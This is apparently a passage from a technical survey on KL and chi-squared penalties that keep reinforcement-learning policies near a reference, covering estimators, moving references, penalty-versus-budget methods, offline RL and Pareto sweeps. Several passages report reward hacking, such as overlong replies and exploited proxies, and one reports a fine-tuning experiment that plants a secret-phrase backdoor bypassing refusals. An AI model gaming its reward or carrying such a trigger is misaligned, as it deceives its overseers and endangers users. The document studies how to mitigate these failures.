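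For a language model that gives a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy, because the policy does not influence which prompt it receives. The language-model experiment therefore compares only KL with chi-squared. GPT-4o mini also judged the trained models against the reference. Across five runs, the chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL models won between 12% and 54%, a wider range because one run had exploited the proxy. In conversations over several turns or tasks with tools, actions influence later states, so the choice between actions and occupancy matters.

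Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients for these results by looking at the true reward, which a real user does not have. In the traffic task, cutting the chi-squared coefficient from 0.00004 to 0.00001 lowered the true reward from −1.15 to −54.35. The theorem gives a coefficient of σ_P · √(1 − r²), but the best value was a fifth of σ_P in three tasks and a fiftieth in the pandemic task. The formula gives values that low only for correlations of about 0.98 and 0.9998, so unless the proxies were that strongly correlated with the true reward, the best results came from penalties too weak for the guarantee.

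The guarantee can also be uninformative. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which the lower bound never rises above zero, even though some policy improves both rewards. Their implementation also clips the discriminator's contribution to the reward, because training failed numerically without clipping, and discards the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating chi-squared. The experiments therefore test a weakened form of chi-squared, since the extreme ratios are what distinguish it from KL.

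### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

A language model's KL divergence is an average over all possible replies, so developers estimate it from samples. For the simplest estimate, they draw replies from the trained model, add up log w over the tokens of each reply, and average the sums. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) point out that this estimate is rough and can be negative, though a true KL divergence never is.

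The first example in this reference, where the probabilities of two answers go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, shows why. A sample of the first answer gives ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.50 and a sample of the second gives ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08. Their average, with weights 0.2 and 0.8, is the correct 1.36 nats, but the average over a small batch can be far from that. Laidlaw and colleagues add 1/w − 1 to each term, where w is the ratio inside the logarithm. The added part averages to zero, so the expected value stays the same, but the two samples now give 2.00 and 1.20, which are both positive and much closer together.

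At each position in a sampled reply, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Samuel and colleagues use these probabilities to compute the exact KL divergence for the next token, then add the values along the reply. The sum has the same expected value as the simple estimate but a lower variance, and it takes almost no extra computation.

Rare outputs remain hard to detect from whole replies, and the chi-squared divergence, which is the most sensitive to them, is also the hardest measure to estimate. If the trained model gives a certain reply with probability 0.01, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the simple estimate in the earlier example would be −0.01 nats instead of 0.08, and the chi-squared estimate would be near 0 instead of 100. Each occurrence in the batch would add about 100 to the chi-squared estimate.

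Reported values also depend on how one averages over tokens. Suppose a model gives one reply of 100 tokens with a total log ratio of 2 nats, and another of 400 tokens with 4 nats. The average per reply is 3 nats. The average over all 500 tokens is 0.012 nats per token, and averaging within each reply first gives 0.015. Only the per-reply average can be compared with the curve in the previous section.

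The choice between averaging the KL per token and summing it over the reply also affects training. With replies of 500 tokens, a penalty weight of 0.05 on the per-token average equals a weight of 0.0001 on the sum. The per-token average also falls when the model pads its reply with tokens that the reference would have written too. Samuel and colleagues sum the KL over each reply but divide the reward part of the loss by the total length of the sampled replies. If the deviation per token stays the same, doubling the length of the replies therefore doubles the relative weight of the penalty.

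### A poor, narrow or recent reference

A policy kept close to a poor reference retains some of its faults. Samuel and colleagues found this when they varied the brief supervised training that precedes reinforcement learning. The final Norwegian model scored 94.2 on an automatic fluency test when that training used 1,000 English examples, and 91.0 when the examples were machine translations into Norwegian. The experiment changed both the starting point and the reference, so it does not show how much of the drop in fluency came from the penalty.

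The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* is also relative to the reference. It limits how far a policy can fall below the reference, so a policy that meets it can still be bad if the reference is bad. In the pandemic task, a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, while the best penalised policy of any kind reached only −10.24, not far above the reference's −12.26. In the insulin task, the policy trained on the true reward scored −43.4, the best penalised policy −47.6 and the reference −72.6, so staying close to the reference lowered the score much less.

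If the reference is so narrow that it never visits a state, any policy that visits that state has infinite KL and chi-squared divergence from it, even if the visit would improve both rewards. Mixing in some random actions widens the reference. The grid-world reference, for instance, acts at random 10% of the time. This lets policies visit more states with finite divergence, but it also means that harmful actions add less divergence, and it lowers the reference's return.

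The reference can instead be a recent checkpoint of the model being trained, as in reasoning training with reference resets. The penalty then no longer pulls the model away from what it has learned since the start of training, whether useful skills or bad habits such as overlong answers.

### References that move during training

He and colleagues combine the initial model π₀ with the current policy π_t in a method called Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR). It penalises deviation from both:

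β · [α · D(π, π₀) + (1 − α) · D(π, π_t)]

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the initial model π₀. Adding the two logarithms shows that the combined penalty equals, up to a constant, β times the KL divergence from a single reference proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α), where π_t is the current policy. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the initial model gives the first with probability 0.01 while the current policy gives it with probability 0.25. The combined reference then gives that answer with probability 0.055 if α = 0.5 and 0.19 if α = 0.1.

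At each step, DAR samples replies from the current policy and trains the model to imitate them, weighting each reply by (π₀/π_t)^α · exp(A/β). The *advantage* A is the reply's reward minus the average reward of the replies to the same prompt. The weight is high for replies that score well and that the initial model would also have given. DAR caps the weight at a fixed value so that a few replies cannot dominate.

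In one set of experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from a larger model's scores, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's replies with those of the initial model. DAR won an average of 92.4% of comparisons across summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, against 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of its lead over GRPO came from summarisation (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were nearly equal on harmlessness. Adding the second KL term to PPO raised its win rate on helpfulness from 80.9% to 88.4%, so the combined reference seems to help even without DAR's weighted imitation.

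He and colleagues also vary β and plot reward against KL, and DAR's curve lies above those of the other methods on all three tasks. However, the KL values are not comparable across methods, because the plot shows DAR's interpolated penalty, which gives only partial weight to the distance from the initial model. The rewards are comparable, and DAR's peak reward is higher on summarisation and helpfulness. The plot therefore supports the claim that DAR reaches higher rewards, but not that it does so while staying closer to the initial model.

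If every update reached its exact optimum, training would converge to the policy proportional to π₀ · exp(r/(αβ)), which is also the best policy under an ordinary penalty on distance from the initial model with weight αβ instead of β. In the three-answer example with β = 1 and α = 0.1, the final policy gives the best answer almost every time. It is about 0.0002 nats from its moving reference but 2.99 nats from the initial model. DAR also rescales advantages and caps weights, so real runs will differ, but any benefit over a fixed reference with a smaller β must come from the path training takes.

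When α = 0, nothing ties the policy to the initial model, and the exact process has no stopping point below the highest reward. In He and colleagues' experiments, this setting led to reward hacking. Replies became needlessly long, and 8% of them never reached an end marker.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu et al., 2026) replaces the fixed reference with corrected versions of the model's own replies. The initial model acts as the refiner. It receives the prompt and the reply from the model being trained, and is told to repeat the reply if it is correct and otherwise to change as little as possible. If the corrected reply earns a higher reward than the original, the model being trained also learns to imitate it. In one example, the refiner fixes an indexing error in a program, and the reward rises from −0.3 to 1.0.

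On code generation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method raised the average share of problems solved at the first attempt from 25.2% to 33.0%. DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, reached 29.3%. Training took 26.3 hours instead of 17.8. In separate runs on dialogue and code, the reward kept rising with the refiner but leveled off with a fixed KL penalty, and training without any constraint eventually collapsed. Ma and colleagues had raised the learning rate until training with the fixed penalty began to collapse and then retuned the penalty, so the comparison was made under conditions that are especially hard for a fixed reference.

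The refiner offers little protection against a flawed reward. The method keeps only corrections that score higher, so if the proxy rewards an exploit, the method discards corrections that remove it. This matters less for code with thorough unit tests than for dialogue, where a learned reward model provides the score.

In the refiner runs, the distance to the corrected replies stayed low while the KL divergence from the original model kept growing. Staying close to a moving reference therefore puts no fixed limit on the distance from the original. With DAR, one can use αβ to estimate the eventual pull towards the initial model, but the refiner has no corresponding number. Anyone who needs to bound the distance from the original model has to measure and limit it directly.

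## Setting a penalty or a hard limit

After choosing a reference and a measure, a developer must decide how training will keep the policy close to the reference. The developer can set the penalty weight β and accept whatever deviation results, set the budget K and let an algorithm find the weight, or forbid some actions outright. A penalty and a budget often produce different policies in practice, although in theory they can produce the same ones.

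### When a budget and a penalty give the same policy

Suppose the policy may be any probability distribution over answers, and the aim is the highest return J(π) with a deviation D(π, π_ref) of at most K. If K is positive, the reference satisfies the limit with room to spare. The return is linear in the answer probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so a standard theorem of convex optimisation applies. It guarantees a number β ≥ 0 such that the best policy within the budget also maximises

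J(π) − β · (D(π, π_ref) − K)

and such that β · (D(π, π_ref) − K) = 0 at that policy. Since βK is a constant, the first expression is the penalty form. The second condition leaves two possibilities. Either the best policy uses the whole budget, or β is zero and the budget makes no difference.

In the earlier example with three answers, a budget of 0.25 nats corresponds to β = 1 and a budget of 1.11 nats to β = 0.5. In each case, β is the slope of the front at that point. With a budget of 3.00 nats or more, the policy can give the best answer every time, so the budget no longer constrains it and β is zero. A budget of zero allows only the reference policy, which no finite β produces exactly, because any finite penalty still allows a small move towards better answers.

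Going from a penalty to a budget is easier and doesn't require convexity. Let π be the best policy at some β, and let K be its deviation. A policy with more return and no more deviation would have a higher penalised score than π, which contradicts π being the best at β. So π has the highest return of any policy with deviation at most K. Raising β also never increases the deviation. Suppose π₁ is best at β₁ and π₂ is best at a larger β₂, with deviations D₁ and D₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own β, and adding the two inequalities gives (β₂ − β₁) · (D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0, so D₂ is at most D₁.

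*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) proves a recent version of the equivalence for language models trained towards one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. To raise the reward without losing the other side entirely, the researchers limit the KL divergence between the share of answers that express each perspective and a target mix. They also keep the usual penalty on deviation from the original model in the objective. For every tolerance above zero and below the divergence that training without the constraint would reach, they prove that replacing the limit with a penalty on this divergence, at some matching weight, gives the same unique best policy. The divergence under that policy equals the tolerance. With a looser tolerance, a weight of zero is enough, and an exact match to the target requires the weight to grow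 without bound.

The lemma covers one prompt at a time, and the matching weight can differ between prompts. The practical method uses one fixed weight and combines the answers to all relevant prompts before comparing them with the target. In two runs with the same weight, the divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. The lemma does not predict these quite different final values.

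### Where the equivalence fails

The set of policies that a neural network can represent is usually not convex. A single network may be unable to reproduce the average of the answer probabilities of two networks of the same size. As a result, some policies on the Pareto front can be optimal for a budget but not for any penalty weight.

In the invented table in the first section, policy A had a return of 14 at 2 nats and policy C had a return of 17 at 6 nats. Add a policy E with a return of 15 at 4 nats. A budget of 4 nats selects E. Under a penalty, E beats A only if β is below 0.5 and beats C only if β is above 1, so no β selects it. An algorithm that adjusts β to reach 4 nats would hover around 0.75 and switch between A and C. Its average deviation could be close to 4 nats even though no single policy it produced was.

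Training is also noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare.

A penalty acts only on the behaviour it measures. Dierking and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions with a KL penalty that compared only the relative probabilities of the offered answers. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the second strongest they tried, the trained models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of 13%, the lowest of any setting. The remaining 87% went to outputs the penalty did not cover.

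The most common practical problem is the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the optimal policy at a fixed β to

π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(10 · r(a)/β) / Z = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/(β/10)) / Z

which is the optimal policy for the original rewards with β divided by 10. With β = 2 in the three-answer example, the best policy deviates by 0.05 nats and gives the best answer 11% of the time. If the rewards change from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 10 and 20, the same β gives a deviation of 2.79 nats, and the best answer appears 97% of the time. A budget of 0.05 nats would have selected the same policy on both scales, with the matching weight rising from 2 to 20.

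New preference data can change the scale of the reward, and with it the deviation, substantially even if every training setting stays the same. When Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on unanimous preference labels, the median reward gap between the two answers to a question ranged from 0.08 to 0.50. With labels split 55 to 45, the median gap was at most 0.01. At a penalty weight of 0.1, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 55, and a gap of 0.01 by 1.1.

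### Fixed weights, controllers and dual ascent

The simplest procedure is to keep β constant throughout training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tests this with its own training method, APA, on a model with 125 million parameters. On the one random seed shown, training with weights of 0.1 and 1 settled at different levels of deviation and reward. A fixed weight suits a developer who plans to train several policies and choose among them. Someone who needs a particular deviation may have to do several runs to find the right weight.

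Ziegler and colleagues instead let β vary so that the deviation approaches a target K. After each measurement, their controller computes a relative error and adjusts the weight in proportion to it:

e = (D − K)/K, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured deviation is 9 nats and β is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, which the clipping reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. A measured deviation of 60 nats would have the same effect. Clipping protects training from a single bad measurement, but doubling β then takes at least 35 updates, and a policy can move far past the target in that time.

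The 2023 experiments also used PPO with a controller of this kind, starting from β = 0.05. Partway through, the reward began to fall because the policy had moved so far that the penalty dominated the reward. A controller usually lowers the reward when it pulls a policy back after an overshoot, so telling whether training has broken requires looking at the deviation as well as the reward. The starting weight also still matters. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports a search over starting weights from 0.2 to 0.4, even though its runs used adaptive KL control. The researchers discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20 nats, since large divergences tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

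*Dual ascent* derives its update from the Lagrangian argument. For any β, the highest value of J(π) − β · (D(π, π_ref) − K) is an upper bound on the return attainable within the budget, because policies within the budget lose nothing from the second term. The best β makes this bound as low as possible. The slope of the bound with respect to β is K − D, where D is the deviation of the best policy at that β, so a step downhill is

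new β = max(0, β + η · (D − K))

where η is a step size. (Some papers call the procedure dual descent.) In the three-answer example with a budget of 0.25 nats and η = 0.5, starting from β = 0.5 gives weights of 0.93, then 0.95, and so on towards 1. This assumes that the policy reaches its optimum after each change of weight. In real training, the policy moves only part of the way before β changes again.

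Researchers use the same update for many kinds of limit. *ARES* (2025), which trains models to reason about text and images, applies it to a moving average of the KL divergence over prompts. Constrained RLHF methods, such as the one in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), use one multiplier for each constrained reward model. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the multiplier changes after deployment, without retraining. It starts at zero, rises after each episode whose cost exceeds the budget, and cannot pass a preset maximum. The agent therefore becomes more cautious only after it has exceeded the budget, which would be unacceptable if a single violation could do serious damage.

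A controller and dual ascent respond differently when the reward scale changes. If all rewards grow tenfold, the matching β does too. The controller changes β by percentages and needs at least 116 updates at its maximum rate to reach the new value. Dual ascent changes β by absolute amounts, so with the old step size it has to add nine times the old matching β. Both eventually correct for the new scale, but the policy may exceed the budget in the meantime. Both also lower β whenever the deviation is below K, so they tend to use the whole budget even if the last part of it only exploits errors in the reward.

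A policy that meets a budget during training can still exceed it later. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) uses dual ascent to limit how many clarifying questions a coding model asks. With a budget of one question per problem on average, the model from one run asked 0.86 questions per problem on a separate set of 417 test problems, while the model from another asked 1.07, a statistically significant violation. Each multiplier update relied on a batch of only 32 episodes. A developer who needs a firm limit therefore has to test the finished policy on new prompts or states and reject it if it exceeds the limit.

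### Fixed and adaptive weights in offline learning

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) includes an early comparison of fixed and adaptive weights. Its framework, BRAC, allows researchers to change one part of an offline learning method at a time. The paper starts with BEAR, a leading method at the time, which uses dual ascent to keep the policy within a set distance of the logged behaviour. BEAR measures this distance with *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares actions sampled from the two policies by their average similarity and is zero when the distributions match.

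With the recommended threshold, BEAR's weight rose throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty. The threshold may have been lower than the network could reach, or lower than the noise in the distance estimate, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum then tuned both versions, trying five thresholds for the adaptive weight and five values for the fixed one. They used four simulated walking and running robots, each with five data sets of a million steps. Both versions usually did much better than the partly trained policy used to collect the data, and the fixed weight did consistently but modestly better than the adaptive one. However, they chose the best settings by running the policies in the simulator, which a real offline user cannot do. The values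 that the algorithms estimated during training did not reliably show which policy would do best.

Later methods have made this difference less important. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, list average scores over 18 data sets, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. BEAR scored 52.4 and BRAC 54.0, slightly above plain imitation at 49.9, while two newer methods scored 85.2 and 88.2. The newer methods rely mainly on caution about uncertain predictions rather than on a penalty for leaving the logged behaviour.

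More recent evidence favours adapting the weight. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) train policies that turn random noise into an action over many small steps. They first show that if every estimated value is within ε of the truth, the policy based on the estimates is within 2ε/β nats of the policy based on the true values. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 nats at β = 1 and 4 nats at β = 0.05. A small fixed weight therefore allows large mistakes, while a large one gives up gains even where the estimates are good.

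Their method adjusts the weight to keep the KL divergence between complete noise-to-action sequences within a budget. This divergence is never smaller than the divergence between the final actions, so the budget limits that divergence too. They also build the weight into the process that generates the actions. They argue that when the penalty is only a term in the training loss, a strong signal from the value estimates can push the policy far beyond its target.

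On a simulated robot-arm task, two methods with fixed weights fell from over 80% success to near zero, while the adaptive method stayed stable. Across 50 other tasks, the adaptive method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 46% for the best alternative. Adaptation may not explain the whole gain, because the methods differ in more than how they set the weight. The best budget varied between tasks, so a user still has to tune it. The algorithm responds to the size of the deviation, not the accuracy of the estimates, so it can limit the damage from bad estimates without detecting them.

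### Average limits and limits for each case

Most of these procedures control an average over states or prompts. Suppose a plant spends 0.1% of its time in a fault state. A new controller that deviates by 5 nats there and nowhere else has an average deviation of 0.005 nats, although it may have abandoned the fault response that operators relied on. A limit for each state would prevent this, but it would need a separate multiplier for every state where the limit binds. With a neural network, one can also confirm that the limit holds only in the states one tests.

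Combining answers across prompts before measuring the divergence, as Dierking and colleagues do, gives an even weaker limit. If the target is an equal mix of two perspectives, a model can meet it by answering half the questions entirely from one perspective and half entirely from the other. By convexity, a limit met on every prompt also holds on average, and a limit on the average divergence also holds for the combined answers, but neither implication holds in reverse.

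*Learning to Stay Safe* gives risky examples smaller budgets indirectly, by changing the penalty weight. A safety score s between 0 and 1 estimates how harmful a training example or batch is. It comes from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before any text appears, or from another language model that grades the replies. The weight on the KL term is

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

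and the weight on imitating the training example is 1 − β. With invented limits of 0.1 and 0.9, a harmless example gets nine times as much weight on imitation as on staying close, and the most harmful example gets the reverse. No example has a numerical ceiling on its deviation, so these are budgets only in a loose sense.

In one supervised fine-tuning experiment, the training data taught five models to refuse ordinary harmful requests but comply when a secret phrase was present. For Llama-3.1-8B, 92% of harmful requests containing the phrase succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 21% with fixed regularisation and 4% with the risk-based weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 93%, 46% and 13%. The risk-based weight had a smaller advantage when all the training examples were harmful. For two of the five models, its results were then within a percentage point of those with fixed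 regularisation, probably because the examples' risk scores differed little.

Staying closer also kept some of the original models' faults. Without the secret phrase, 19% of harmful requests succeeded on the original Qwen2.5-3B. The fixed version reduced this to 2% because the training data included refusals. The risk-based version reduced it only to 13%. The classifier can rate a harmful request as risky even when the answer is safe, and the stronger penalty then makes the model learn that answer more slowly.

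*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets the penalty weight for each example, but for a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It uses the outputs of the current and reference models, which training already computes, to estimate how the model would behave under slightly different penalty weights. This avoids training a separate model for each weight.

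### Excluding actions outright

With a penalty, the new policy can favor almost any action that the reference sometimes takes, if the action's estimated value is high enough. A rule that excludes actions prevents this. Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and Trichelair introduced in 2017, counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the reference's probability for that action and can redistribute only the remaining probability.

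Suppose the reference chooses three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The data contain them 500, 200 and 4 times, and their estimated values are 1, 2 and 5. A learner that relied only on the estimates would always choose the third action, based on four samples. With a threshold of 50, SPIBB leaves that action at 0.1 and moves the other 0.9 to the second action. SPIBB allows large changes where the data support them, so the overall deviation from the reference can be large, and here it is 0.99 nats. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Laroche and Trichelair prove that, with high probability, the new policy's return is at most a set margin below the reference's. In continuous problems exact counts are useless, because the same state almost never occurs twice.

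For continuous actions, Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) fits a model of the logged behaviour, samples N candidate actions from it, adjusts each by at most Φ, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. If the candidates for a steering value lie between 0.15 and 0.35 and Φ is 0.05, the policy cannot choose 0.9, however high its estimated value. Without the adjustment, choosing among N samples can multiply an action's probability by at most N, so the KL divergence from the fitted model is at most ln N, or 2.3 nats for 10 samples. This bound holds at any reward scale, but it only limits divergence from the fitted model, which may produce actions that the real controller never took.

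In the 2019 comparison, BCQ consistently improved on the partly trained policy that supplied the data, but it always did clearly worse than a KL penalty with a tuned fixed weight. Wu, Tucker and Nachum tuned BCQ's Φ and learning rate, and noted that tuning its other settings might have helped.

| Choice | What it guarantees | What one must tune | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | The best return at the resulting deviation, if training reaches the optimum; no ceiling on deviation | β, again after any change in reward scale | Runs with the same β end at different deviations |
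| Adaptive controller | A push towards the target deviation; no ceiling during training | Target, starting β, speed of adjustment | A long overshoot, then a falling reward as the penalty grows |
| Dual ascent | The average budget, if the policies form a convex set, training is accurate and the steps are suitable | Budget and step size | β keeps rising, the policy switches between extremes, or new data show a violation |
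| Weight based on risk | A stronger pull to the reference where the risk score is high; no ceiling for any example | Lowest and highest weights, risk estimator | Harmful examples with low scores change behaviour, or the reference's faults persist |
| SPIBB | The reference's probabilities wherever data are few | Count threshold | Little improvement if the threshold is too high, losses against the reference if it is too low |
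| BCQ | Actions within Φ of samples from the fitted behaviour model | N, Φ and the behaviour model | Little improvement, or actions that the logs do not support |

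## Measuring the Pareto front and choosing a policy from it

Trained networks can fall short of the ideal curve, and two runs with the same penalty weight can end at different deviations. Developers therefore have to measure which combinations of return and deviation training reaches. They usually do this with a *sweep*, in which they train policies at a range of settings, measure each one and keep those that no other measured policy dominates.

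### Running a sweep

The reference policy has no deviation, so it is one end of the front and needs no training. A run with a very small penalty gives the other end. It makes sense to space the penalty weights in between by a constant factor, for example 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Near the reference, the best policy's deviation is about s²/(2β²), where β is the penalty weight and s is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference, so halving β roughly quadruples the deviation. Evenly spaced weights would leave a wide gap at the high-deviation end. A second round of training can fill the widest remaining gaps.

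A sweep can mislead if it covers the wrong range of settings. Jacob and colleagues describe earlier work on chess that added search, with a standard engine's settings, to a network imitating human players. The search made the network much worse at predicting human moves. When Jacob and colleagues tried a different range of settings, search improved the predictions.

With a fixed amount of computation, more settings also mean less training for each. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of initial policies for a simulated hopping robot with two rewards, keeping total training at 1.5 million steps. Fronts from 3, 6 and 11 initial policies scored 1.38, 1.39 and 1.32 on a measure of the area they cover. The difference between 3 and 6 is well within the variation between runs, but 11 seems to have been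 too many. Doubling the total training with 6 policies raised the score to 1.45.

Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds. The averages over these runs describe what another developer can expect from the method, but someone choosing a policy to deploy should treat each run as a separate candidate, because the averages may not match any one policy. For example, if three runs at β = 0.1 end with returns of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9 at deviations of 4, 5 and 9 nats, the average return is 1.6 and the average deviation is 6 nats, but none of the three policies has both values.

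An evaluation should measure return and deviation on prompts or starting states not used in training, and use the same ones for every policy. This makes comparisons more precise, because a hard prompt lowers every policy's score. For example, if rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, an average over 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. If the difference between two policies on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 0.4, the average difference has a standard error of 0.02.

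The next step is to remove every dominated policy, but small measurement errors can change which policies are dominated. The *bootstrap* roughly estimates how much this matters. One draws a new sample of the held-out cases with replacement, recalculates every policy's return and deviation, finds the front again, and repeats perhaps 1,000 times. If a policy is on the front in only half of the samples, it is unclear from the data whether it belongs there. Resampling the cases does not measure the variation between seeds, which needs to be reported separately.

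Keeping only the policies that measured best also makes the front look better than it is. If five equally good policies have independent measurement errors with a standard error of 0.1, the highest measured return will exceed the true return by 0.12 on average. Measuring the chosen policies again on new cases removes this bias.

### Comparing methods at equal deviation

Comparing two methods' returns at the same penalty weight can be misleading, because the methods may deviate by different amounts. Suppose that at the same weight, method X reaches a reward of 2.0 at 10 nats and method Y reaches 1.8 at 4 nats. Y might still do better than X if allowed to deviate as much. If another run of Y reaches 2.4 at 12 nats, sending a quarter of requests to Y's first policy and the rest to its second gives an average reward of 2.25. Because KL divergence is convex, the deviation of this mixture is at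 most 10 nats, so Y is the better method at 10 nats.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compare their method, KLQ, with PPO in this way. KLQ rearranges the formula for the best policy in a sequential problem to express the long-run value of a token as

Q(s, a) = β log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] + V(s)

KLQ then trains the network so that these values match estimates based on the rewards for sampled replies. Changing the values changes the policy, so KLQ needs no separate policy update. Brown and colleagues also prove that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified version of PPO, which gives some reason to expect similar results.

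Brown and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in dialogues, varied β, and plotted reward against KL divergence on held-out prompts. The two methods had very similar curves on both tasks. Reward did not always rise with KL divergence, which they attribute to substantial noise, and they could not do many repeated runs. The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage for either method but could easily have missed a small one.

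GPT-4o mini, used as the judge, preferred KLQ's replies to PPO's at every penalty weight β tested. The comparison paired models with the same β, not the same measured deviation, so a difference in deviation could explain part of the preference. It also used only 32 prompts per task, each judged twice with the replies in opposite orders. If the two judgements of a prompt usually agree, an 80% confidence interval around a win rate of 50% extends about 11 percentage points either way. The comparison used the same prompts for every β, so the repeated wins are weaker evidence than wins on separate prompts would be.

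Comparing methods at equal deviation also requires the same deviation measure and the same reference policy for every method. The comparison of DAR with other methods did not meet this requirement.

Papers often reduce a whole front to one number, the *hypervolume*. With two objectives, this is the area of all combinations that the front dominates, down to a chosen worst point. The choice of that point can change which method scores higher. Suppose one method yields a single policy with a return of 14 at 2 nats, and another yields a single policy with a return of 17 at 6 nats. With a worst point of 10 at 8 nats, the areas are 4 × 6 = 24 and 7 × 2 = 14, so the first method scores higher. Moving the worst point to 10 at 20 nats changes the areas to 4 × 18 = 72 and 7 × 14 = 98, so the second does. Showing the measured points avoids this problem.

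### Finding policies that no penalty weight selects

A sweep over β can miss parts of the front. In the invented example from the previous section, no penalty weight selects policy E (a return of 15 at 4 nats), because it lies below the straight line from A (14 at 2 nats) to C (17 at 6 nats). Any method that maximises a weighted sum of the objectives has this problem.

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) presents Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), an algorithm for finding policies on the Pareto front. IPRO solves a sequence of constrained problems, and in each one it searches for a policy that is better than a given point on every objective. Each result rules out part of the space left to search.

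In the example, IPRO would start from the two ends of the front, which are the reference (a return of 10 at 0 nats) and C. Any other policy on the front must have a return between 10 and 17 and a deviation between 0 and 6 nats. The algorithm measures how much a policy improves on the worst values in these ranges (a return of 10 at 6 nats), divides each improvement by the size of its range, and maximises the smaller of the two results. A improves the return by 4 out of 7 and the deviation by 4 out of 6, so it scores 0.57. E improves them by 5 out of 7 and 2 out of 6, so it scores 0.33, and the search selects A.

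Two rectangles now remain, one covering returns of 10 to 14 at 0 to 2 nats and the other covering returns of 14 to 17 at 2 to 6 nats. IPRO searches the larger one next and finds E, the only policy inside it. Three more searches find nothing, which completes the front. The remaining rectangles also limit how much the algorithm can have missed at any stage. Once it has found A, for instance, any missing policy has either a return of at most 17 and a deviation of at least 2 nats, or a return of at most 14 and a deviation of at least 0 nats.

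With each axis scaled from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, IPRO needs at most 19 searches for two objectives and 271 for three. These guarantees assume that every search finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. Reinforcement learning can miss such a policy, so IPRO records its searches and corrects earlier results if a later policy contradicts them. It cannot detect a failure that no later policy contradicts.

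Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO on three simulated tasks with five seeds each. In one task, a submarine trades treasure against fuel, and maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives cannot find some of the best policies. The table shows, for each method, the largest gap between a policy on the best known front and the nearest policy the method found.

| Method | Submarine | Mining cart |
|---|---|---|
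| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 |
| IPRO with A2C, another policy-gradient method | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| IPRO with DQN, which learns action values | 0.0 | 1.11 |
| Weighted sums, GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Weighted sums, Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 |

The mining task has, by design, a front that weighted sums can cover completely, and the weighted-sum methods did better than IPRO on it. IPRO also needs more training data than methods that learn many policies at once, because each search yields only one policy.

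Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches in C-MORL, which first trains a few policies on different weighted sums and selects those in the least crowded parts of the front. From each one, it then improves a single objective while keeping each of the others at or above a set share, such as 90%, of its latest value. C-MORL covered the largest area on all ten of their benchmarks, which had two to nine objectives.

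Both algorithms were designed for several rewards and need some changes when one of the objectives is deviation. The change is small for squared distance between the actions of two deterministic controllers, because each action has a fixed penalty in each state. With KL divergence, an action's penalty depends on the probability that the current policy gives it, so training has to recompute the penalty after every update. C-MORL's 90% rule also stops making sense. If deviation counts as a negative reward, a policy at 5 nats has a value of −5, and keeping 90% of that would mean reducing the deviation to 4.5 nats. A rule that allowed 10% more deviation at each step would let it grow to 2.6 times its starting value in ten steps, but a policy that started at the reference, with zero deviation, could never leave it. A fixed budget in nats avoids both problems.

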